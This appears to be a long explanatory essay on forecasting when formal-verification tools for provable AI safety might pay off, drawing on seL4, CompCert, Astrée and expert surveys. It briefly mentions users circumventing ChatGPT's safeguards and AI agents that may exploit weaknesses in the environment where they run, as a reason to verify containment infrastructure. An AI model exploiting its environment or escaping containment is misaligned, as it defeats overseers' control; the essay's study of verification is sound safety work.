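# Choosing a reference class for when provable AI safety tools could pay off

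## What is being forecast, and what a reference class is

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking software, hardware and other systems. Provable safety tools apply these techniques to AI. They are meant to guarantee, by proof rather than testing, that an AI system or the infrastructure it runs on meets a stated requirement. Such a tool helps against the worst risks only if it arrives before a deadline, the last date when it could still affect the first AI systems able to cause catastrophe. People with "short timelines" think this deadline is probably only a few years away.

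A funder or researcher deciding whether to back this work therefore needs to estimate how long it will take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of ways for countries to check one another's compliance, rates provably safe AI as of medium feasibility and 3 to 15 years away. The catalogue appeared in June 2025, so that range runs from 2028 to 2040. Someone with short timelines would back the work if they expected it to take 3 years, but not if they expected it to take 15.

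The record of earlier formal methods includes both very slow and fairly fast cases, so it does not narrow the range by itself. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, concede that for decades the field promised software without exploitable bugs but could not deliver it. They then describe a project run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, in which engineers started with an easily hijacked drone and 16 months later handed over a version that professional attackers failed to break into. A forecaster who takes the drone project as the precedent will expect a short wait for provable AI safety, rather than the long one suggested by the earlier decades.

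### What a proof covers

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses the example of a program that should return the absolute value of a whole number x, which is x if x is zero or more and −x if x is negative. The programmer writes a specification next to the code, and the guide's first attempt requires only that the result, y, be at least 0. Dafny automatically searches for a proof that this holds for every possible x. It finds one here; if it hadn't, it would not compile the program. Testing cannot show that the specification holds for every x, because a tester tries inputs one at a time and there are infinitely many.

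Now replace the code with a program that ignores x and always returns 0. Dafny accepts this program too, and correctly so, because 0 is at least 0. The specification was too weak. The guide eventually tightens it to

y ≥ 0 and (y = x or y = −x)

which only the absolute value satisfies. Verification has moved the burden from writing correct code to writing a correct specification. That is often a good trade, since specifications tend to be shorter and more direct than code, but it depends on somebody being able to say exactly what they want.

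A program that has been proved correct can also fail because the proof rests on a false assumption. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a binary search, a routine for finding an item in a sorted list, that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in a well-known book. The routine repeatedly finds the midpoint of part of the list by adding two positions and halving the sum. On a machine whose largest integer is 2³¹ − 1, the sum turns negative once the list has about a billion entries, and the program crashes or worse. The bug went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bentley wrote his proof for human readers, but a proof assistant (software such as Lean that checks each step of a proof people write in it) would have accepted the same reasoning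 if its user had specified integers with no upper limit.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most ambitious version of this idea for AI. They start from the weakness of testing, noting that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release even though evaluators had examined it for months. They propose replacing tests with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

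One of their examples is the screening of DNA orders. Labs can order custom genetic sequences, and an AI system might decide which orders are safe to fill. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and to accept the beneficial ones. The order alone doesn't show whether a sequence is dangerous, so the verifier also needs a world model, in this case a mathematical account of how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier must then show that, according to the model, the risk from a given sequence stays below a fixed bound. In this architecture, no output reaches the outside world until the verifier approves it, and the AI system can remain a black box.

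Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale of how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | What it supplies | A low rung | A high rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How the system's actions affect the world | Level 1 of 5: a trained black-box simulator | Level 4 of 5: models verified as sound abstractions of physical law |
| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable | Level 1 of 7: the intuitions of a pool of human judges | Level 7 of 7: everything people might want, in every context |
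| Verifier | The evidence that the system complies | Level 1 of 10: ad hoc testing | Level 9 of 10: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues count a guarantee as strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above, and even then the guarantee is relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, they calculate that the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37% if the error rate is one in a thousand, and 99% if it is one in a hundred thousand. A proof about a long-running AI agent would therefore mean little without an extremely good world model, which is one reason critics doubt the whole approach for open-ended settings.

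Dalrymple, who directs a programme on this at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, allowed for something short of the full goal from the start. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (Dalrymple, 2023) says that formally verifying fully general AI "may be impossible". Dalrymple hopes that, for particular ambitious tasks, general AI can help write problem specifications and then solutions that a verifier can certify.

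### The model and what surrounds it

Much of the disagreement about feasibility goes away once one specifies what is to be proved. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone has to define harm and model the world well enough to trace advice to its consequences. Proving that nobody can log in to a server without the right credentials requires a description of the server and its software, and some assumptions about the attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues list the login case among the "low-hanging fruit", along with DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

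Recent research agendas make a similar distinction. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), methods for giving high-confidence, quantitative assurances are currently neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems. It instead proposes formal verification for code that AI systems write, containment measures, and scaffolding (the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues in more detail for verifying the infrastructure, because AI agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the environment where they run, and a proof can remove an entire class of weaknesses while a patch removes a single instance. It claims that verification can secure substantial portions of the vulnerable components but cannot eliminate all risks.

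The historical record is weighted towards conventional software, which matters a great deal for a forecast. The successes that Fisher and colleagues cite include a verified operating-system kernel and a verified compiler, both with specifications that experts could write down. These are close precedents for verifying the infrastructure around an AI model, but remote ones for proving how a general AI system behaves. A lag taken from them would probably be too short for that kind of proof.

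### Forecasting from past cases

The case for using precedents comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for DARPA, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. People planning a project rely on singular information even when they have little of it, so they underestimate how long the project will take. For example, a building will be finished on time if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak weather. Each is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Kahneman and Tversky recommend asking how long such projects usually take instead of listing what might go wrong, an approach people now call the outside view.

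In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells an episode from Kahneman's career. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it would need another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when making one of the optimistic guesses. The team carried on, took eight years, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

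A reference class is the group of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one. In Flyvbjerg's version of reference class forecasting, the forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The method has been used mostly in transport, where construction costs exceeded forecasts on average by 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. In 2004 the UK's transport department and Treasury decided to use it when appraising large transport projects.

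The details of the new case still count for something. Kahneman and Tversky want the final estimate to lie between the class average and the forecaster's own guess, and closer to the average the less predictable the outcome is. If r stands for predictability, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), one can write this as

estimate = class average + r × (own guess − class average)

Suppose a research team expects to deliver a provable safety tool in 3 years, similar efforts took 20 years on average, and predictability, r, is 0.2. The corrected estimate is 20 + 0.2 × (3 − 20), or about 17 years. If similar efforts had averaged 5 years, the estimate would be 4.6 years. When r is this low, the estimate depends far more on the choice of class than on the team's own guess.

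That is uncomfortable, because the choice is hardest for new technology. Flyvbjerg says much the same about projects without obvious precedents, and *Reference class forecasting*, a review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, finds that questions remain about the method's validity and limits even as its use spreads. Kahneman and Tversky thought some predictions were essentially unique, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. For awkward cases, they suggested changing the quantity one predicts. Development projects in different technologies may have incomparable costs, but their percentage overruns can still be compared, since these depend on how realistic planners are. Similarly, a drone's software and an AI system have little in common as products, but for both one can measure the lag between a stated starting event and a stated payoff.

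### The reference class problem

Even after measuring lags, a forecaster has to choose whose lags to use, because any case belongs to many classes. A patient may be fifty years old, a smoker and a runner, and each of these groups has its own death rate. Combining the descriptions helps only up to a point, because the class soon contains only the patient, leaving no past cases to estimate a rate from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treated it as a problem for frequency definitions of probability, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main accounts of probability face it as well.

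More data would not solve the reference class problem for this forecast. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes a large number of predictions at once, as a lender does with borrowers. The statistical tools do not solve it for an individual case, such as the arrival of provable AI safety tools.

There are three serious candidates for the reference class. In academic diffusion, a method spreads from university research into industry without a central deadline or buyer. A mission programme is a funded effort with a fixed end date, a named target system and outside tests of success. The obvious example is HACMS, the DARPA project with the drone. An in-house team consists of verification specialists who check their own employer's products, as at Amazon's cloud business.

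Work on provable AI safety arguably belongs to all of these classes. Most of the people who wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* were at universities, but its first author ran a programme at a public funder and another author worked at the AI company xAI. Choosing among the classes therefore takes an argument about causes: whether anyone has set a date and a target, whether a buyer is waiting for the result, and who pays for the specifications and proofs. Kahneman and Tversky describe a trade-off in any such choice. A broad class gives a better estimate of the distribution but may be too mixed to compare with the case at hand, while a new case can easily fall outside the range observed so far in a narrow class.

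## Defining the payoff and dating the start

Before measuring lags in any of these classes, a forecaster has to choose which event counts as the payoff and which event starts the clock. Estimates in medicine differ in these choices even when they give the same number. Research is often said to take 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* and found few they could compare. Three estimates came to 17 years, but each measured a different stretch of the process. One of the three was the sum of other people's figures for single stages, and it became 17 to 23 years when Slote Morris and colleagues allowed for the range in one of those figures.

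### Five levels of payoff

A payoff could be anything from a published proof to a world where no AI system can do serious harm. The five levels below cover that range, and each has a test that an outsider could apply using public evidence.

| Payoff level | Test |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | A published, machine-checked proof covers a system that can do real work, and its authors list their assumptions |
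| First deployment | Somebody outside the research project relies on the verified system in normal operation |
| Routine use in one organisation | An organisation uses it in one product after another, as normal practice |
| Wide adoption | Most organisations in a sector use it, or a regulator in effect requires it |
| Full guarantee for general AI | A proof bounds the harm a general AI system can do in open-ended use, and independent experts accept its specification and world model |

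Even an impressive test flight counts only as a demonstration, because developers can arrange a trial without anybody depending on the result. For routine use, an organisation may either write its own proofs or use software that somebody else has proved correct. The second is easier because the user needs no proof experts.

### The seL4 microkernel

The seL4 microkernel is a good case for these tests because its history is long and well documented. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing can contain the damage from a bug. A microkernel does only the minimum in that mode, such as separating programs' memory and passing messages between programs, and leaves device drivers and file systems to run as ordinary programs. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, while seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of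 assembly when its developers verified it.

*seL4* (Klein et al., 2010) describes the proof that the C code can do only what the specification allows. An abstract specification states what each operation does, for example that the scheduler picks any program thread that is ready to run. An executable specification states how, in this case by searching queues in order of priority. The team first proved that the executable specification agrees with the abstract one, and then that the C code agrees with the executable specification. Verifying the C code exposed 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also come up in testing and other checks. The proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct.

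The team used Isabelle/HOL, a version of the proof assistant Isabelle. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) traces its main ideas to a system built in Edinburgh in the 1970s. Isabelle's first release came in 1986, according to *Comparison of Two Theorem Provers* (2018).

Even the kernel project has two start dates in documents from the seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel. *seL4 20th Anniversary* (2024) lists a pilot project in 2004 and the full project, L4.verified, in 2005, while *History* puts the start of L4.verified in 2004. The end is clearer. Isabelle users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the team removed its last "sorry" on 29 July 2009. It released the code and proofs as open source exactly five years later.

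seL4 came into use more slowly. It first flew on a Boeing helicopter in July 2015, in trials for HACMS, and was demonstrated on a quadcopter a month later (Trustworthy Systems, *SMACCM* project log). Heiser (2022), one of the kernel's creators, dates the first defence products to about 2018. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) mentions a communication device approved for defence use up to the "secret" classification. In September 2024 the electric-car maker NIO began mass production of a model whose operating system includes seL4.

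As of 2026, seL4 is still far from widely adopted. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that it runs in national security systems and several NIO car models, but most successful deployments have involved either the kernel's creators or companies that hired several graduates of their university. By comparison, QNX, a commercial microkernel system without a proof like seL4's, is in more than 275 million cars, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). One session at that summit was about a deadlock in which nobody invests in better verification tools without a market, the market won't develop until authorities require verification, and authorities won't require it until the tools mature. However, the drafters of a European security standard for operating systems have accepted formal verification as a way to reduce certain risks.

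An outsider applying the deployment tests should also check that the proofs cover the version in use. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that a 2026 release fixed security problems, several of them found by the AI company Anthropic, in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs.

### Four places to start the clock

The lag could start at the first idea, the first usable tool, the first dedicated funding or the decision to build. For seL4, the first idea was to keep the trusted part of an operating system as small as possible. Klein and colleagues describe that idea as 40 years old, which dates it to about 1970. The first usable tool was Isabelle, released in 1986. The 2004 pilot is the closest to a first dedicated funding date, and the start of the full project in 2005 marks the decision to build. The table gives the lag in years for each pairing.

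| Start | Demonstration (2009) | First deployment (about 2018) | Routine use in one organisation (2024) | Wide adoption (not by 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idea (about 1970) | 39 | 48 | 54 | more than 56 |
| First usable tool (1986) | 23 | 32 | 38 | more than 40 |
| First dedicated funding (2004) | 5 | 14 | 20 | more than 22 |
| Decision to build (2005) | 4 | 13 | 19 | more than 21 |

The completed lags range from 4 to 54 years, all for the same software, seL4. The table has no column for the full guarantee because a kernel could never provide one, so seL4 gives no direct evidence about how long a full guarantee would take.

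Some of the dates are debatable too. Early versions of Isabelle could not handle higher-order logic, which the seL4 proof uses, so one could date the first usable tool to the 1990s, when researchers were already verifying cryptographic protocols in Isabelle/HOL. That would take roughly a decade off the second row. The 2024 date for routine use is generous, since NIO launched only one model with seL4 that year. If a demonstration counted only once anyone could rerun the proof, its date would move to the open-source release in 2014, and the shortest lag would rise from 4 years to 9.

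The most useful starting event is the latest one that the new effort has already reached. Proof assistants that can handle the software around an AI model already exist, and public funders such as ARIA support work on provable safety. The funding row is therefore the natural comparison for that software, with 5 years to a demonstration and 14 to a first deployment. For the behaviour of a general AI system, researchers arguably still have no equivalent of Isabelle, because they lack a usable tool for building the world model and specification. The closer match is seL4's history before 1986, and the lags are much longer. Whichever event a forecaster picks, they need to use it for every case in the class.

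### How much work the proof took

A lag in years also depends on how many people work on the problem, so it helps to know the effort in person-years too. Published figures for seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years, mostly because they include different things.

Fisher and colleagues count 22 person-years, with 2 for design and implementation, 11 for the proof and 9 for research and better tools. A table in the same article gives 13, which leaves out the research and tools. Klein and colleagues report almost the same breakdown, with 30 person-months for design and code and about 20 person-years for the proof, including 9 for tools and libraries. The highest figure is in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, where Klein also counts exploratory work and models that the team later dropped.

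| What the figure includes | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Proof of this kernel alone | 11 or 12 |
| Kernel proof, design and code | 13 |
| Kernel proof, tools and libraries | 20 |
| Kernel proof, tools, design and code | 22 |
| All parts of the project, including discarded work | about 25 |

The usual figure of 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of C also slightly overstates how much code was verified. About 1,200 of those lines are start-up code, which the team assumed to be correct, so the proof covers about 7,500.

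Twenty-five person-years spread over the four or five years to July 2009 is only five or six people working full time. A larger team might have finished sooner, but probably not in proportion, because the verifiers spent much of the first phase building a framework and libraries that the later proofs needed.

Changes to the kernel require further verification work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. An organisation that wants to keep using verified software has to do this maintenance, which is not counted in the lag to a demonstration.

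### Errors that distort a lag

People cite seL4 because it succeeded. Klein also mentions two pioneering attempts to verify an operating system, PSOS and UCLA Secure Unix, which did not get much beyond the specification. A third project, KIT, produced a proof of the code in the late 1980s, but for a very simple kernel. A forecaster who collects only completed proofs will overlook the chance that a project never finishes. This is survivorship bias, and its usual sign is a list of cases with no failures. Some of the medical studies that Slote Morris and colleagues reviewed had this bias by design, because they started from successful treatments and worked backwards.

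Looking only at successes can greatly overstate the chance of an early payoff. Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020), in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, cite a failure rate of about 90% or higher for vaccine candidates. Suppose that one candidate in ten succeeds and that half of the successes take ten years or less. A new candidate then has a 5% chance of succeeding within ten years, but an estimate based only on the successes would be 50%.

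Censoring is a different problem. An effort that is still in progress has no end date, so forecasters tend to leave it out of the average. The seL4 proofs, for example, cover only one processor core at a time. Klein and colleagues already had a multicore version on their research agenda in 2010, the team was working on it in 2020, and in March 2026 Heiser described the verification of a design with a separate kernel on each core as still in progress. That is a lag of at least 16 years.

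The remedy is to keep the unfinished case and record it as "more than 16 years". Suppose five projects began in 2010, and three finished after 4, 6 and 8 years while two are still running in 2026. The average of the finished three is 6 years, but the median of all five is 8 years, however long the last two take.

Censoring can also make progress seem to speed up. Of the projects that began in 2020, only those that took six years or less can have finished by 2026, so recent projects will appear to have short lags even if nothing has changed. Developers' predicted completion dates are a poor substitute for the missing data. *seL4 in Australia* predicted that verification of a kernel version for mixed-criticality systems, where safety-critical and less important tasks share a processor, would be finished in early 2020. The main proof arrived in 2026 and covers only one type of processor.

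The remaining error is to date the start too late, which leaves out time spent on earlier projects that the work built on. The first helicopter flight came three years after HACMS began in August 2012, but ten years after the start of L4.verified. Fisher and colleagues say that the existence of seL4 and a verified compiler was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. Similarly, a team at Oxford hoped in 2020 to have a COVID-19 vaccine ready within the year, but Hanney and colleagues point out that the team's research went back well before the pandemic and included work on a vaccine for a related coronavirus.

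Cost figures can also leave out inherited work. Klein puts the seL4 verification at about $700 per line of code for the whole project, and at less than $350 for the work on the kernel alone. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a blog post from the seL4 team (microkerneldude, 2016), gives less than $400 per line for design, code and proof together, excluding one-off spending on tools and libraries. The lower figures are reasonable for a team that can reuse those tools. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar new kernel to take 6 person-years instead of 20. A forecaster who uses a late start date or a low cost figure as a precedent should therefore list what the earlier team had on its first day and check that the new team has something equivalent.

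## Academic research that spread slowly into industry

The first candidate for the reference class is academic diffusion, in which a method spreads from universities into industry without a deadline. In a 1985 study, Samuel Redwine and William Riddle estimated that this takes 15 to 20 years for software, and people still quote that figure.

### Where the 15 to 20 years come from

Redwine and Riddle gathered case studies of technologies that had mostly begun in the 1960s and 1970s. Pfleeger (1998) lists them in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*. They include broad fields such as compiler construction and formal verification, concepts such as structured programming, military standards for software development, and products such as the Unix operating system. The average time was 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23. (Medicine's usual figure is also 17 years,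 but this is a coincidence.) Pfleeger complains that Redwine and Riddle defined "technology" imprecisely, which seems fair, since their cases include things as different as an Air Force regulation and an operating system.

To compare such different things, Redwine and Riddle divided each history into six phases. Locklear's master's thesis, *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (2019), retells the study in detail and gives the event that ends each phase. The last column below roughly matches those events to the five payoff levels.

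| Phase | What marks its end | Nearest payoff level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | A key idea, or a clear statement of the problem | None |
| 2. Concept formulation | A clear solution in a paper or demonstration | None |
| 3. Development and extension | A usable version | Demonstration |
| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | Use outside the group that developed it | First deployment |
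| 5. External enhancement and exploration | Substantial evidence of its value | Routine use in some organisations |
| 6. Popularisation | Use by 40%, then 70%, of the community | Wide adoption |

Pfleeger and Locklear differ on when the 15 to 20 years start and end. In the sentence that Pfleeger reproduces, the figure covers the time until a technology "can be popularized", which is the end of phase 5. Locklear's summary treats it as the time to widespread use, which would be somewhere in phase 6. Pfleeger counts the 11 to 23 years from concept formulation, while Locklear counts the same years from basic research, one phase earlier. Counting from a developed technology instead cuts the average from 17 years to 7.5, so a forecaster could correctly take either number from this study.

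The average also has a censoring problem. Locklear gives the phase that 14 of the cases had reached by 1985. Only six had reached popularisation, and the average presumably leaves out the other eight. Formal verification was one of those eight, still in phase 5. The average that people now apply to provable AI safety therefore probably excludes the technology closest to it.

Redwine and Riddle were cautious about such uses. According to Locklear, they thought they had too few cases to establish a typical timeline, and that predicting one technology's timeline from those of others would be difficult if not impossible. They put more weight on circumstances. They thought pushing a technology towards widespread use was nearly pointless without a clearly recognised need, but that adoption was almost instantaneous when people were already waiting for the technology. If they were right, one technology's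 adoption lag is a guide to another's only when demand for the two is similar.

### CompCert

CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. A bug in a compiler can break a program that has been proved correct. CompCert's developers, led by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, set out to remove that risk by proving the compiler itself correct in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq.

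The property they proved is semantic preservation. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, state it as an implication about a source program S and its compiled version C:

S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec

In words, if every possible behaviour of the source program S satisfies a specification, so does every possible behaviour of the compiled code C. The compiler may settle choices that the C language leaves open, but it cannot add behaviour that the source program ruled out. CompCert works in 20 passes through 11 intermediate languages. Its developers proved the main passes correct one at a time, and because each pass's output language is the next pass's input language, the separate proofs combine into a proof about the whole chain.

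The theorem does not rule out mistakes in the source program, which a correct compiler will carry over into the compiled code. The proof also depends on hand-written descriptions of C and assembly language, and it does not cover preprocessing, assembling or linking.

Within those limits, the proof has held up very well against attempts to break the compiler. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares the results from different compilers, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two best-known open-source compilers. Its users then tested CompCert for six CPU-years, concentrating on the code generator, and found bugs only in the parts without a proof. Another testing tool, Orion, found 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM and none in CompCert.

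CompCert's timeline is less impressive. According to Huang and colleagues, the project began around 2005, the first public version came out in 2008, and a commercial version followed in 2015. The public release meets the test for a demonstration, 3 years after the start. The commercial release doesn't prove that anyone relied on CompCert, but by 2018 the German engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen had used it in certified control software for emergency generators at nuclear plants. The first deployment therefore came 10 to 13 years after the start.

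Much of the delay between release and deployment came from practical problems that had little to do with proofs. Companies needed the compiler to produce debugging information, and they had to rework existing source code that contained hand-written assembly or instructions meant for another compiler. They also had to accept programs that ran 10 to 20% slower than those compiled with an optimising version of GCC.

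Very few people worked on it, either. Leroy put the development at about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years in 2009, and Huang and colleagues give 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2016. Six person-years over eleven years averages just over half a person at a time. That looks low for a project that also produced three PhDs, but even if the true effort was three times as large, the team averaged fewer than two people.

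### Abstract interpretation and Astrée

Abstract interpretation took much longer to reach industry but then spread more quickly. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory in 1977. It lets an analyser cover every possible run of a program at once by replacing exact values with coarser ones.

Suppose an analyser has to check whether a program can ever divide by zero. It can replace each number with its sign, leaving five cases to track: zero, positive, negative, impossible and unknown. Adding two positives gives a positive, but adding a positive and a negative gives an unknown, since the sum could be positive, negative or zero. If the analyser works through the whole program and finds that the divisor is always positive, no input can cause a division by zero. If the divisor is unknown, the analyser raises an alarm, which may be false. The designer must choose abstractions fine enough to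 keep false alarms rare but coarse enough for the calculation to finish.

By the usual account, a group at the École normale supérieure in Paris began building an analyser called Astrée in 2001. In 2003 it proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, such as division by zero and numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. Airbus was applying it to the A380's software by the end of 2004, a few months before the plane first flew.

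| | CompCert | Astrée |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | About 2005 | 2001 |
| Demonstration | 2008, after 3 years | 2003, after 2 years |
| First deployment | 2015 to 2018, after 10 to 13 years | 2004, after 3 years |

Astrée reached a demonstration 26 years after the 1977 theory and deployment after 27. Neglect explains at most part of the 24 years before 2001, because researchers were improving the theory and computers were becoming fast enough to run the analysis. From 2001, it took only about two years to reach the demonstration and three to reach deployment.

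Part of the reason is that Astrée proves something modest, the absence of run-time errors. That property means the same for every program, so nobody had to write a specification for the A340, but proving it does not show that the software steers the aircraft correctly. The other part is that the developers were working for Airbus, which had an aircraft to finish, and could tailor their abstractions to one family of flight-control programs. Those three years look more like a mission programme than like academic diffusion, which makes Astrée an awkward member of this class. The 27-year lag measures diffusion, so a forecaster who uses the 3-year lag instead has arguably changed reference class.

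### Thirty-two verified systems

Huang and colleagues looked beyond famous successes like CompCert and Astrée for a wider population of systems. Starting in December 2020, they circulated a questionnaire, which turned up 10 relevant systems. They also followed references through the literature until they had 65 candidates. They kept the 32 that were both formally verified and deployed. Of these, 21 are still in use or under development.

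Their definition of deployment is generous, since it includes any system that is publicly available on the web. EiffelBase 2, a library of basic data structures with a proof of full correctness, is on the list, although most Eiffel programmers still use the older library. CoCon, a system for managing academic conferences, had been used for two conferences. Some of the 32 systems would therefore count as demonstrations but would barely qualify, if at all, as first deployments.

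The survey's table lists functional correctness, meaning that the software does what its specification says, among the properties proved for 19 of the 32 systems. Most of the others have proofs of narrower security or safety properties or, for compilers, of semantic preservation. Huang and colleagues name machine learning and AI software among the application areas missing from their sample.

The table gives an effort figure for 24 systems, and the median is only 2 person-years. The range is enormous.

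| System | What the proof covers | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| CoCon (conference management) | Confidentiality | 0.25 |
| HACL* (cryptographic library) | Correctness, memory safety, security | Under 1 |
| CompCert (C compiler) | Semantic preservation | 6 |
| iFACTS (UK air traffic control) | Correctness, memory safety, no run-time exceptions | Over 50 |
| Sizewell B (nuclear reactor protection) | Correctness | 250 |

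Some of this range depends on size, and some on how precise the specification is when the work begins. The HACL* developers could start from published internet standards that define exactly what each cryptographic algorithm must compute. Turning a standard into a formal specification was straightforward, and the simpler algorithms took about one person-week each, while those that needed arithmetic on very large numbers took several person-months.

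CoCon shows the risk of verifying only a small part of a system. The second conference to use it exposed a bug that could have leaked the confidential information the proof was meant to protect. The bug was in the web interface, outside the verified core. CompCert's errors were also outside the verified part, but CoCon's bug was enough to defeat the purpose of the proof. A similar gap around an AI model's verified container would matter more.

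The survey cannot provide a success rate because published papers usually report successes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and companies may not publish at all. They also found little information on whether later updates to these systems were verified. The survey does provide a rough check on whether diffusion was speeding up. The projects run from 1989 to 2021, and new ones appeared at a nearly constant rate from 2005 onwards. Better proof tools and faster computers had not produced a visible surge by 2021, when the search ended, but this is not evidence about the effect of AI-written proofs.

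### What the experts blame

For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 leading specialists to answer 30 questions, and 130 did. These specialists are the people best placed to explain the slow spread, but they also have a stake in the answer. Only 3% called the impact of formal methods on industrial software development a success, while 64% called it a partial success and 29% a partial failure. About two-thirds thought the methods were ready for extensive industrial use only to a limited extent. Thirty-five years after Redwine and Riddle placed formal verification in phase 5, it had not clearly reached phase 6.

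Hardware is an exception. Several respondents noted that chip companies have used formal methods for years and that the gap between research and practice there has virtually closed. This fits Pfleeger's criticism of the 40% and 70% thresholds. A technology may suit only some of the profession, so its spread should be judged against the people it could help. By that standard, formal methods may have spread further than the overall figures suggest.

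Asked what limits adoption, the experts could choose up to 12 obstacles from a list. The most popular were these:

- engineers lack training in formal methods (72%)
- academic tools have limitations and no professional maintenance (67%)
- the methods don't fit into the industrial design cycle (67%)
- the learning curve is steep (64%)
- developers are reluctant to change how they work (62%)

Few blamed the methods themselves; 13% agreed that other approaches to software quality work better, and 8% that formal methods address the wrong problems. That is to be expected from a panel of the field's leading figures, and a survey of engineers who had tried the tools and given up might look quite different. The top answer is also open to doubt. Huang and colleagues report that on one very ambitious project, engineers with varied programming backgrounds easily picked up the verification language and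 tools. But everyone on the EiffelBase 2 team had a PhD in computer science, and they see the level of competence required as a major barrier to wider use.

The complaint about tools is more convincing because the experts were partly blaming themselves. Two-thirds agreed that academic researchers put too little effort into usable, robust software. Many explained in the comments that universities reward new results and that hardly anyone pays a researcher to maintain a tool. A company considering formal methods in 2020 might therefore have found a good theorem and a prototype whose developer had stopped maintaining it after graduating.

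### Does provable AI safety belong in this class?

Provable AI safety has much in common with these cases. It began with theory, relatively few people know how to do it, and there is no obvious buyer for a proof about how a general AI system behaves. If the work stays in universities, it will probably have the same problem with unmaintained tools.

It is unclear whether the past delays reflect how hard the work was or how little demand there was for it. Perhaps one or two people at a time worked on CompCert for a decade. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows how much larger the effort can be when the customer is determined. The UK's nuclear regulator set very demanding reliability requirements for the software that shuts the reactor down, and the team checking that software grew from 15 people in 1992 to 95 at the end. Huang and colleagues put the work at 250 person-years over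 four and a half years, an average of about 55 people at once. The analysts finished the job with 1990s tools, on software that other people had already written.

Other evidence points to indifference. Pfleeger notes that development teams in the late 1990s were writing Java programs while the Java standard was still changing, and that many companies adopted a popular model for improving their software processes before anyone had measured its effects. Companies don't need 17 years, or even good evidence, to adopt something they want. In a survey by Garavel and colleagues, 56% of the experts said that many companies pay too little attention to software quality and security.

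But demand has not always been enough. Britain's Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods for safety-critical systems in the 1990s, but this did not make them ordinary practice across the software industry. The experts' most popular research priority (70%) was making verification algorithms work on larger systems, a technical problem that purchasing rules cannot solve. Sizewell B also started with written requirements, so the analysts had the laborious task of turning them into mathematics but did not have to discover what a safe shutdown was.

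How well this reference class fits again depends on what the proof is about. Companies have their own reasons to want secure servers, so for the infrastructure around an AI model, the 10 to 13 years CompCert took to reach a first deployment, or seL4's similar lag, looks more like a pessimistic estimate than a typical one. A well-funded effort with a customer could probably be faster, although it would still have to fit the verified component into existing systems.

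Academic diffusion is the closer match for the behaviour of general AI systems. The field has a key idea but not yet a clear solution, which places it in Redwine and Riddle's second phase. If that phase began in 2024 with *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and if their range applies, the technology would be ready to spread between 2035 and 2047, with an average of 2041. Those dates assume the field will succeed, because the range is based only on technologies that did.

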